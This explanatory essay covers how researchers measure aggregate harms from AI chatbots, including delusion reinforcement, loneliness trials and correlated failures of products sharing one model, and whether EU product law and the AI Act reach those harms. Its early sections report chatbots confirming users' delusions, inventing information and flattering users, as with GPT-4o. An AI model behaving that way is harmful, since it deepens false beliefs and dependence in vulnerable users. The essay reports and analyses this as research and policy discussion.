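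One study looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, leave moral judgements to Claude, or let it make important personal decisions. The most common severe form was "reality distortion potential", in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. This occurred in 0.076% of conversations. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases among them.

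The average combines subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of software conversations, which made up roughly 40% of all use. If programmers moved to another product, Claude's average would rise without any change in Claude.

The word "potential" matters because a user may ignore what the chatbot says. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower limit, since people can act on a delusion without returning to tell Claude.

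More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human rater's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation mild would also come within one level of every human rating except severe. The base-rate problem applies here too. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, such mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% of conversations rated severe. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

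### Higher ratings and an unexplained rise

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so the researchers studied changes over a year using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't their own, and these users often said they regretted it. Approval ratings can therefore help detect harms that users notice, but users may also rate a conversation highly when they haven't noticed its harm. OpenAI had used the same kind of rating as a training signal for its GPT-4o update.

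The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the share kept rising over several months, and a new model's effect should appear more abruptly. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of the rise, since the share also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Alternatively, better models may make fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people press the thumbs-down button over broken code, and personal conversations fill more of the sample. In that case the measured rate would rise even if typical conversations hadn't changed. The researchers could not decide between these explanations.

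### An early warning from Reddit

Researchers outside the companies can study what users say in public. For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), Dai, Garcia and colleagues collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that opened one day after ChatGPT did. They looked for changes in what people wrote about using PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), a method that does not use a fixed list of topics.

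PuLSE turns each post into a vector. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild each vector from a handful of recurring features, then finds 64 features in the posts. A language model gives each feature a name, such as using ChatGPT as a therapist. As new posts arrive, PuLSE runs two kinds of statistical test. One checks whether the features still describe the posts well, and if they don't, PuLSE learns a new set. The other tracks features that a person has picked out and raises an alert when one becomes more than 5% more common than before.

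Repeating an ordinary significance test every day for years will almost certainly produce a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore used "anytime-valid" tests, which keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit (10% in this case) no matter how long they run.

On the old posts, the earliest alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Looking back over the whole period, Dai and colleagues found that the share of forum posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support grew from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to rise around when GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

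This result is promising, but the researchers chose which feature to follow with hindsight. When the tests used the first set of features, learned from ChatGPT's first 16 weeks, they never raised an alert. The match with GPT-4o's release is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitted trend could change direction only on the dates of twelve major releases. The alert also came after public discussion had begun. Dai and colleagues cite a Washington Post article on AI therapy published four days before the alert, on 25 October 2024, and OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in a document published with GPT-4o that August. PuLSE could still have added a measured trend at a time when most press coverage consisted of personal stories.

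Forum posts are an imperfect guide to how people use ChatGPT. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, probably because writing code with ChatGPT was no longer new. Message counts are also imperfect, since they show how common a use is but not how much it matters to people. Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional matters. Yet when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints on the forum involved emotional support or attachment.

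A rise in emotional use doesn't necessarily mean a rise in harm. In 20% of the posts about therapy but not companionship, users told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact. An alert from PuLSE is therefore a reason to investigate whether people are getting better or worse.

### Why a measured rate is not a measured harm

Measuring the harm chatbots cause requires knowing how the same people would have fared without them, and none of the three studies has a comparison group. If similar people who never use ChatGPT show signs of psychosis just as often, then OpenAI's 0.07% reflects no harm from ChatGPT. Even comparing users with non-users would not show whether chatbots cause distress, because distress can also lead people to use chatbots. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking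 countries. Its results suggest that lonely people seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may make them lonelier.

The groups in these studies also differ from the public and from each other. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and Claude's users do a lot of programming. A rate measured in one group may not hold for everyone who uses AI.

Much of the damage happens outside the chat logs. A developer would learn that a user had lost a job only if the user mentioned it. Morrin and colleagues studied accounts submitted through a form on the website of the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Social isolation appeared in 57% of the accounts and job loss in 17%, and four described a death by suicide. People fill in the form because they have been harmed, so the accounts can't show how common the harm is. Morrin and colleagues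 offer their results as an early signal, not an estimate of prevalence.

Hospital records provide a way to count cases without relying on chat logs. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes described psychosis that had worsened with chatbot use. For 17 of them, it was a first psychotic episode. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure converges with OpenAI's estimates, but the similarity means little because theirs is a share of one hospital's patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of messages and of weekly users. The hospital figure is probably also too low, since the search could find a case only if a clinician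 had recorded the patient's use of AI.

Many people use more than one chatbot, so each company sees only part of the pattern. Of Morrin and colleagues' 185 accounts, 126 involved ChatGPT, and others involved Character.AI, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Copilot or Replika. *Who's in Charge?* describes a group of conversations in which people who believed they had a cosmic mission told Claude that other AI systems had confirmed it. This looked like independent evidence to the users, but no single company could have seen the whole exchange.

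Privacy rules limited even Anthropic's own researchers to analyzing single conversations, so they couldn't link repeated conversations in which one person discussed the same delusion. Outside researchers can't run the analysis without the company's data. Anthropic's team did publish the instructions it gave its models, so another AI company could produce comparable figures if it chose to.

### What would show cause?

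The most direct way to establish cause is an experiment that randomly assigns people to use a chatbot or go without one. With enough people, the two groups will otherwise be alike, so any later difference probably comes from the chatbot. Researchers should choose their measures in advance, include measures of life outside the chat, cover every chatbot a person might turn to, and continue long enough for slow effects to appear. Such experiments have been rare. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that a well-known 2025 trial compared different ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that abstained.

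For the gravest harms, an experiment would have to be enormous. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would develop psychosis during a study without a chatbot, and that chatbot use doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need n people in each group, where

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0001)² ≈ 235,000.

A controlled trial of whether chatbots cause psychosis would have to keep nearly half a million people enrolled, with half of them avoiding every chatbot. It would also be unethical to expose people to a chatbot expecting some to become psychotic. Evidence on such harms will probably have to come from medical records linked to chat logs, or from comparing people who happened to receive a new model at different times.

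Common, milder effects can be detected, and two experiments published in 2026 measured them from opposite directions. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Fortune (2026) reports that 12,365 people took part, half in each group. Those who talked to chatbots became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Fortune also reports that they enjoyed the conversations. However, the experiment tested personal conversations that participants were asked to have, and most people use chatbots mainly for practical tasks.

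### What happened when people stopped using AI

The other experiment is closer to ordinary use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. For 84% of participants, work and other productive tasks were the most frequent use.

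Participants who stopped using chatbots for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03), and were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment. They also met more people in person. Neither their working time nor their emotional state changed significantly. Some said that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked a chatbot. If this explains the result, searching conversations for signs of harm would not have detected the effect, because a request for a recipe looks harmless.

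An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. It would move an average person about 4 percentile points from the middle of the loneliness scale, which most people wouldn't notice, but it could still matter across a large population. As a rough illustration, suppose that loneliness follows a bell curve and that AI use raises everyone's score by 0.10 standard deviations. If 5% of people were above the threshold for severe loneliness before, 6.1% would be above it afterward, an increase of 11 million people for every billion users.

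That calculation goes well beyond what Zhao and colleagues showed. They had planned the study to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found, so their estimate is imprecise. All the participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study may have missed people who depend on it heavily. Participants knew which group they were in, and could have reported feeling better because they expected to. About 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of those who gave up AI for two weeks, though adjusting for this gave similar results. The benefit was greater among people with older accounts, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. This is some evidence against the theory that AI crowds out human company, because if it did, the heaviest users should have benefited most.

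Other trials make the picture less clear. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which a chatbot reduced students' negative mood, but after two weeks only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Together, the trials give little reason to expect chatbots to cure loneliness, and some reason to think that certain kinds of use increase it slightly. They don't establish how chatbots affect psychosis or suicide.

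All these experiments assigned individuals, which limits what researchers can learn from them about harm to a whole society. When one person gives up AI for two weeks, her friends and colleagues keep using it. She can ask a colleague for ideas, but his may come from a chatbot, and he may have stopped asking for hers. An experiment that assigns individuals would miss the effect of his use on her, because people in both groups are exposed to such effects. To measure them, researchers would have to assign whole schools, workplaces or towns, or study places that adopted the same tool at different times.

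## Why do product-approval rules struggle with harms spread over many products?

Suppose that 1,000 companies each sell a different product, and that each product has a 1-in-10,000 chance of serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure somewhere that year is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Now suppose all 1,000 products run on one foundation model and fail only when the model does. The chance of any failure falls to 1 in 10,000, but if the model fails, all 1,000 fail together.

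| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Expected number of failures in a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that ten or more products fail in a year | Practically zero | 0.01% |
| Failure rate in each product's approval file | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The expected damage is also the same in both cases if each failure does the same damage regardless of the others, but failures that happen together usually do more. When one hospital's software fails, ambulances can take patients to another hospital, unless the software there has failed too. Suppose, for example, that damage grows with the square of the number of products that fail in a year. The expected damage is then 0.11 units if the failures are independent and 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100 units if the products share a model, or about 900 times as much.

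The shared model would also look safer for a long time. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure is 63% if the products are independent, but only 0.1% if they share a model. A failure in an independent product would also warn everyone else. A regulator who went by past accidents would therefore prefer the shared model, even though it is more dangerous.

An assessor could carefully read all 1,000 approval files and find no reason to reject any of them. The usual risk grid plots severity against likelihood, and neither axis measures how many other products would fail at the same time.

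### One product with one purpose

The EU's approach to product safety worked well for years on stable products with a narrow purpose, such as toasters and toys, according to *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 article on the OECD's AI policy site. A toaster is a distinct object, and its manufacturer can say what it is for. With a foundation model, it is harder to say even what the product is. A bank's chatbot is a product, but the model inside it is also a component of many other products. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that regulators should classify a tool by the model it uses, not by how it is packaged. A program that only picks out names from witness statements looks narrow, but if it uses a general-purpose model, it has that model's weaknesses.

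A model also lacks an intended purpose, and most of a conventional assessment depends on having one. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that risk standards assume a specific use and any misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in a text, but the model would have to meet quite different requirements for giving medical advice and for running a job interview. Without a particular use in mind, assessors tend to focus on generic dangers, such as hate speech or leaks of personal data.

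Testing becomes harder for the same reason. If a developer builds a program to predict which borrowers will default, an evaluator knows what to measure, which kinds of cases to include and what the right answers are, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a general-purpose model offers none of these advantages. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results are often a poor guide to how well the model will do a particular job.

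This objection applies more strongly to assessing models than to assessing the products companies build on them. The bank's chatbot has a purpose, so an evaluator can test it on the questions customers ask. The same difficulty arises when people use a product for other purposes, such as when office workers ask a writing assistant for divorce advice.

### How policing loses its evidence

Relins and Birks explain why even a product with a clear purpose may come without evidence that it works. To build a program that matches faces, a developer has to define a correct match, collect labelled photographs and measure the program's errors, because training consists of reducing those errors. This work produces much of the evidence an assessor needs. Anyone can break the error rates down by ethnicity or age, and a study of face matching in one police force is informative about another because the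 task is the same. These programs are also slow and expensive to build, so auditors have some chance of keeping up with them.

With a general-purpose model, an officer can write a few sentences of instructions to create a tool that summarises witness statements, without anyone first defining a good summary. A summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. It can also describe the same behaviour as "aggressive" in one ethnic group and "distressed" in another, which no ordinary error rate would reveal. The tool is in use before anyone has collected evidence about it, and testing becomes optional.

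Police guidance usually relies on a human to check the output. That can work for a risk score, because the officer adds information the program didn't have. But an officer can only check a summary properly by reading the original statements, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

Many frameworks reserve strict scrutiny for "high-stakes" uses, but Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can identify these uses in advance. A summary of an incident report may seem routine, but a supervisor might rely on it to decide whether someone needs protection. If every officer uses AI to draft reports and summarise evidence, the combined effect on what the police force knows could be greater than that of any single high-stakes tool, even though none of those uses would face strict scrutiny on its own.

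Relins and Birks want police forces to stop operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have produced evidence for each task. They argue about the technology without reporting measurements from a police force, and they probably overstate how hard the evidence would be to get. A force could ask experienced officers and a model to summarise the same 500 statements, then ask other officers to compare the summaries without knowing who wrote them. The result would apply only to that task and that version of the model, but it would be useful. Their better point is that building the tool doesn't require anyone to run such a test. They also concede that narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice, so police forces have not always fixed faults they could measure.

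### Individual, collective and societal harm

A conventional assessment looks for people whom the product could hurt. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes three kinds of harm, using the example of a facial recognition system that works badly for people of colour:

- Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as a man whom the police stop because the system mistook him for someone else.
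- Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, whose members may never have met.
- Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares. People whom the system never scans, including white people, have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

Smuha's other examples are the manipulation of voters and the use of AI in public administration. If officials can't judge whether a program has applied the law correctly, they become less accountable for their decisions. This loss of accountability affects even people who will never have a case before those officials.

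Aggregate harm is broader than societal harm. In Smuha's scheme, a rare failure that injures a thousand unconnected people is collective harm, but a shared model that shut down most of a country's hospitals for a week would also cause societal harm.

Smuha gives three reasons not to rely on individuals to challenge these harms. They may not know that an AI system affected them, or be able to prove it (the knowledge gap problem). The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a legal challenge (the threshold problem). And people may agree to a practice because it benefits them, even though it harms others (the egocentrism problem). For example, a voter may consent to give an app her data in return for a free service, and the data may then help someone manipulate an election that affects people who gave no consent.

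Product law avoids part of this difficulty, since an authority can inspect a product and order it off the market without waiting for a victim to sue. But Smuha also points out that societal harm tends to appear late and to come from repetition, and that a single use of the practice may do almost no damage. This undermines the assumption that a manufacturer can foresee its product's harm. For example, the manufacturer of a writing assistant can reasonably predict how it will affect one user, but can't tell from its own product whether a million citizens will use similar tools to write to the same government agency.

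Smuha compares harms spread over many products to pollution, where the smoke of a thousand factories is intolerable even though one factory's smoke may be tolerable. Environmental law requires developers of large projects to assess the effects on the environment before they get permission. A public agency also collects data, and anyone can ask an authority for environmental information without showing a personal interest. These protections don't depend on neighbours proving that they fell ill. Smuha would adapt all three measures to AI, but acknowledges that the health of a democracy is harder to measure than an oil spill.

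### Can product law protect rights?

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the AI Act as a hybrid of two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights, and warn that it can fail if it ignores the differences in how the two work.

Product rules set out in advance what people must do, often with physical limits that a laboratory can check. *The EU AI Act*, a post by constitutional lawyers on the IACL-AIDC Blog, contrasts this with rights such as free speech and non-discrimination, whose content courts work out afterwards as they hear arguments about particular cases.

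Another difference is that product safety rules treat risk as a matter of degree. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an activity either violates a fundamental right or doesn't, so it makes no sense to rank violations by seriousness and accept the trivial ones. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the European standards bodies are reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to rights because they feel they lack the expertise and authority. One option they suggest is for the European Commission to set thresholds itself. For example, a consistent 20% gap between men's and women's scores in a job evaluation tool might trigger an investigation. A company could check its product against such a threshold, but a 19% gap would then seem acceptable, and Ebers objects to accepting smaller violations.

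Adding rights to product law helps more with individual and collective harm than with societal harm. Smuha notes that there may be no right that corresponds to a general loss of trust in elections, for example. Ebers has almost the opposite worry, that assessing risk for society as a whole can lead assessors to dismiss terrible harm to a few people if the average person benefits. Both problems can arise in the same product approval. An assessor who considers only a product's users can't see what the product does in combination with others, and if the assessor also averages over those users, they may overlook a minority whom the product harms.

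### Many makers and a changing design

Product law usually makes one company responsible for a product. Pouget and Zuhdi write that current safety standards assume this company controls the data, the design and the testing, but a firm that builds on someone else's foundation model has no control over the model's training data. Medical device rules offer a partial solution. A manufacturer that includes another company's software in a device must assess that software, and must add its own tests and controls if the supplier's documents are inadequate.

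This could catch a defect in the model, but it would not make anyone responsible for 1,000 products depending on the same model, because each manufacturer would assess only its own use. Smuha calls this the problem of many hands and finds it at three levels: components interact within a system, employees contribute to a decision within an organisation, and organisations affect one another within a network. At the network level there may be no single culprit, which also makes it hard for courts to assign liability.

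Product approval also assumes a stable design, but a developer that hosts a model can change every product built on it overnight. Manufacturers can retest after an update. However, the risk can also grow when the products already on sale stay the same. When a thousandth company adopts the model, the other 999 products work as before, so their manufacturers have no reason to reassess them, even though 1,000 products would now fail together if the model failed, instead of 999.

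### What product rules do well

Defenders of product law can fairly reply that approval is only the first stage, followed by monitoring, renewed review and recalls. Ebers says that truly risk-based regulation requires monitoring throughout a system's life, because nobody can reliably judge a new technology in advance.

These powers have dealt with harms spread over many people. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, five years after approval, because a later trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo. Regulators have also traced a fault through the products of competing companies. Airbags made by the Japanese firm Takata could explode and spray metal fragments at drivers, and the American recall eventually covered about 67 million airbags in cars from more than a dozen manufacturers.

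The Takata recall shows that product law can handle a shared component once investigators know which part is at fault and where it is. Rare failures of a foundation model may be harder to trace. Suppose that 1,000 products have 10,000 users each, and that the model they share seriously harms one user in a million each year. The model will harm about ten people a year, most likely through ten different products. About 990 manufacturers will see no cases, and each of the others will probably see one, which it could easily mistake for a freak accident. If all ten million people used a single product, its manufacturer would have ten similar reports to investigate. Monitoring after sale can therefore detect this kind of harm only if someone combines the reports and knows which products share a model.

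Recall is even less useful against harms that don't come from a defect. If two shops' pricing agents together keep prices high, an inspector may find that each works properly and have no reason to withdraw one rather than the other. Similarly, there is no faulty product to recall if a whole country's students begin to write alike.

A second advantage of product rules is that they give companies clear duties before anyone is hurt. This has worked for some medical AI. Pouget and Zuhdi count 240 AI-based devices that received the CE mark in Europe between 2015 and March 2020, more than half of them for radiology. No standards covered AI in such devices, but assessors could understand them because most of the devices did one narrow job and were trained on well-defined data. Ebers adds that, under medical device law, a diagnostic program whose reasoning nobody can follow can be justified if it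 is more accurate than a transparent one.

The AI Act's duties are less clear. A handbook chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*, argues that many of the Act's main provisions leave critical regulatory tasks to companies without adequate oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments gave more time without fixing this. Even clear duties would have a limit, because a company can fulfil a duty only if it controls the outcome. It can make its own product fail less often, but it can't prevent its competitors from choosing the same model.

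Still, many harms from foundation models come from individual products, and product rules suit these well. A product check could have caught both Grok's sexualised images and GPT-4o's flattery. Examining products separately can also reveal harm that combined figures hide, as it did for Black applicants in the pymetrics hiring data.

### Should rules attach to uses?

Ebers also makes a more basic case against regulating foundation models as such. In his view, the law should regulate the risks of applications and leave the technology alone, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. This would treat technologies with similar effects alike, and legislators wouldn't have to rewrite the law whenever the technology changed. He considers it difficult, perhaps impossible, to say precisely which risks of a general-purpose model are systemic. He also doubts that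 the computing power used in training, which the AI Act uses as a sign of systemic risk, is a good guide to danger. (The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, supported his paper, though he states that the views are his own.)

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at the different ways people use the same model. When people use it to write children's stories, the main concern is unsuitable content. For legal documents, it is invented citations or leaked client secrets, and for computer code, it is security holes. A rule that covers all three uses has to ignore the details that make each of them risky. The uses share mostly technical features, such as the size of the model, so rules for models end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and their effects, and look at the whole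 chain of events through which a use leads to harm.

This is convincing for harms that depend on the setting. A hospital needs to know how often a program misses tumours, and no general test of the model will measure that. Ebers is also right that nobody can attach a meaningful probability to something as vague as damage to society as a whole. But some systemic risks are more definite. In the example of the 1,000 products, the chance that all of them fail together is 1 in 10,000, which is as precise as the figure in any product's file. This is a familiar kind of risk, although regulators would struggle to find that number in practice because they would need to know which products use which model.

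Use-based regulation also doesn't have to judge products one at a time. A financial regulator could examine all the credit-scoring tools in a country together to find out whether they reject the same people, which could catch correlated failure within lending. This would be less likely to catch a fault that affects lending, hiring and medical advice at the same time, because each of the three regulators would see only the part in its own sector, so someone would also have to examine the model itself.

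Use-based rules are weakest against slow changes that come from everyday use. To keep the burden proportionate, they concentrate on dangerous uses and leave most others alone. Ebers criticises the AI Act for separating the two too rigidly, since robots that chat with elderly people can fall outside the high-risk category despite their possible effects on mental health. He would prefer regulators to assess such systems case by case. That might bring the robots under stricter rules, but it wouldn't help with uses that are correctly rated low-risk. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is about as safe as any use of AI, and a regulator would be right to leave it alone, even though such requests may explain part of the loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured.

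## Do the laws in force reach these risks?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set rules for particular uses of AI, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they added a second set of rules for general-purpose models, whatever anyone builds on them. These rules use the term "systemic risk", so they could in principle reach harms that no single product causes. Whether they do depends on the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. The main American laws on advanced AI are even narrower.

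### Which models the AI Act covers

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply only to models "with systemic risk".

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". That list is broad enough to include nearly any aggregate harm. The term "high-impact capabilities" narrows the definition, because the Act limits it to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

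Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a sign of them. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model and each token (word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learned from 17 trillion tokens would therefore need

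6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens it would fall just under. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, puts the number of models above the threshold at around 25.

A provider whose model meets the threshold can argue that it doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors the Commission should consider. Most are technical, such as the model's size and benchmark scores, but one is reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model. The Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach.

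A fairly ordinary model that half of Europe's companies use could therefore end up on the list. Under Article 55, its provider would then have to evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and hacking. But Article 55 relies on the definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3(65). Even if the Commission listed the model because of its reach, the provider could still argue that the most widespread harm it causes isn't a systemic risk, because older models cause it too.

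### What developers have to look for

The EU's code of practice turns these duties into procedures. The code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign.

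Signatories must always assess the code's four specified risks (weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation). They must also look for others, using a procedure that Hacker and colleagues describe. A signatory first lists risks that its model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It draws on what it knows about its model and similar ones, including incident reports and monitoring after release. Then it examines the nature and source of each risk and decides which are systemic.

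The code helps developers a good deal with this. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the number of users, sets off other harms or is hard to reverse. An appendix lists 37 possible sources of risk, including discriminatory bias, a tendency to hallucinate, and interaction or "collusion" with other models. A developer that followed the procedure conscientiously would have to ask whether shops that use its model as a pricing agent end up charging customers more.

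The weakness is that the developer also decides which risks to focus on. Carey expects companies to favour risks they can measure and model technically, and notes that the code's third draft had already moved fundamental rights to a list of risks for "potential consideration". Hacker and colleagues doubt that discrimination or hallucinations will get much attention in practice. In 2025, they thought the Commission would probably leave such problems to the rules on high-risk uses and concentrate on extreme dangers.

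That forecast may have been too pessimistic. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks as something providers of the most advanced models must address. A press release can't amend the code, but a developer that ignored fundamental rights altogether would now be taking a risk.

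### Large-scale discrimination

Suppose a leading model rates the same CV slightly lower under some names than under others, and thousands of employers, lenders and landlords use that model. This would clearly harm fundamental rights, and the harm would spread along the value chain. It is less clear that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, because much simpler programs have discriminated for years.

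Hacker and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether larger models are more biased. Training can reduce open bias in larger models, but one study they cite found more implicit bias in the larger members of the Llama and GPT families. They add that the most advanced models tend to be used for more purposes and trusted more, so the same bias does more damage. To show an impact on the EU market, they argue that biased hiring keeps qualified people out of jobs and so lowers productivity. They conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk, though they warn in the abstract that it may not.

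Their best argument is that the code's own list always treats help with building a chemical weapon as a systemic risk, even though older models can also give some help. So it must be enough for the most advanced models to make a risk considerably worse, even if they didn't create it. A court could well accept this. The case would then depend on whether new models discriminate more than old ones, although the number of employers using the model matters most to a rejected applicant.

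### Correlated hiring errors

The Act's rules on high-risk uses also cover hiring software. They will require the maker of each tool to manage its risks and check its data, but they don't require anyone to find out whether the tool rejects the same people as competing tools do.

The model rules come closer because they cover risks that spread from one model to many products. If a hundred employers use tools built on the same model and all miss the same good candidates, the model's developer is best placed to notice. Specificity may be easier to show here than for discrimination, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more in their errors. But the Act gives each developer duties for its own models. When a model from Google and one from Writer gave nearly all the same wrong answers, neither company could have discovered that by assessing its own model alone.

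A lawyer would also have to classify the harm. It is discrimination if the people whom every employer rejects belong mostly to one ethnic group, but equality law usually doesn't protect people who have only an unusual career or one bad result in a screening game in common. A developer could also deny that there was any net harm to report, since Hedden and Raghavan's objection applies here too. If the number of jobs is fixed, somebody else was hired.

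The best-documented real case is Pymetrics, which built a small model for each client. None of those models was general-purpose, so in Europe such a company would be subject only to the rules on uses, not to the rules on models.

### Emotional dependence

A chatbot that people come to depend on could fall under several parts of the European Commission's *AI Act*, but none fits well. The Act bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and a recital explaining how to read these bans includes harm that accumulates over time. However, a system breaks the bans only if it materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app designed to pressure a lonely teenager not to log off might meet that test, but a chatbot that is simply patient, always available and useful would not.

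Since August 2026, chatbots have also had to disclose that they are machines. This does little for users who already know. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whom Soares interviewed, similarly says that AI can sway people even when they know it is AI.

Under the model rules, emotional dependence could count as a risk to public health. The code's category of harmful manipulation fits less well, because it concerns the strategic use of persuasion or deception. The specificity requirement is again hard to meet, since people grew attached to the companion app Replika years before ChatGPT existed, and some ChatGPT users preferred GPT-4o to its more advanced successor because they were attached to it. The risk may still grow with capability if more capable models make better company, but nobody has shown this clearly enough to settle the legal question.

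The effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured is also small. An individual could not easily call it a significant harm, so the bans are of little use. The model rules apply to effects on a whole market or society, where a small average effect could matter. A developer could still reasonably argue that one imprecise American estimate doesn't prove a significant impact in Europe.

### Is the definition too narrow?

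Hacker and colleagues think legislators confused the question of what counts as a systemic risk with the question of which companies should have to address it. An old model can do widespread damage because thousands of products depend on it, and it may be less safe than a new one because its developer has turned to other work. Yet the law defines systemic risks as those specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission says the list of models with systemic risk may change as the technology advances. Hacker and colleagues point out that a model could then drop off the list because a competitor released a better one, even if its own users and faults had not changed. They would prefer to read the law as setting a fairly fixed standard, but acknowledge that the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, has rejected that reading.

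Hallucinations show the problem most clearly. One study that Hacker and colleagues cite found a hallucination rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. A fault that becomes rarer as models improve can hardly be specific to the best ones, and Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that the model rules don't cover it. The definition therefore depends on the error rate, but aggregate harm depends on the number of false answers, which would more than double if use tripled while the rate fell from 40% to 29%.

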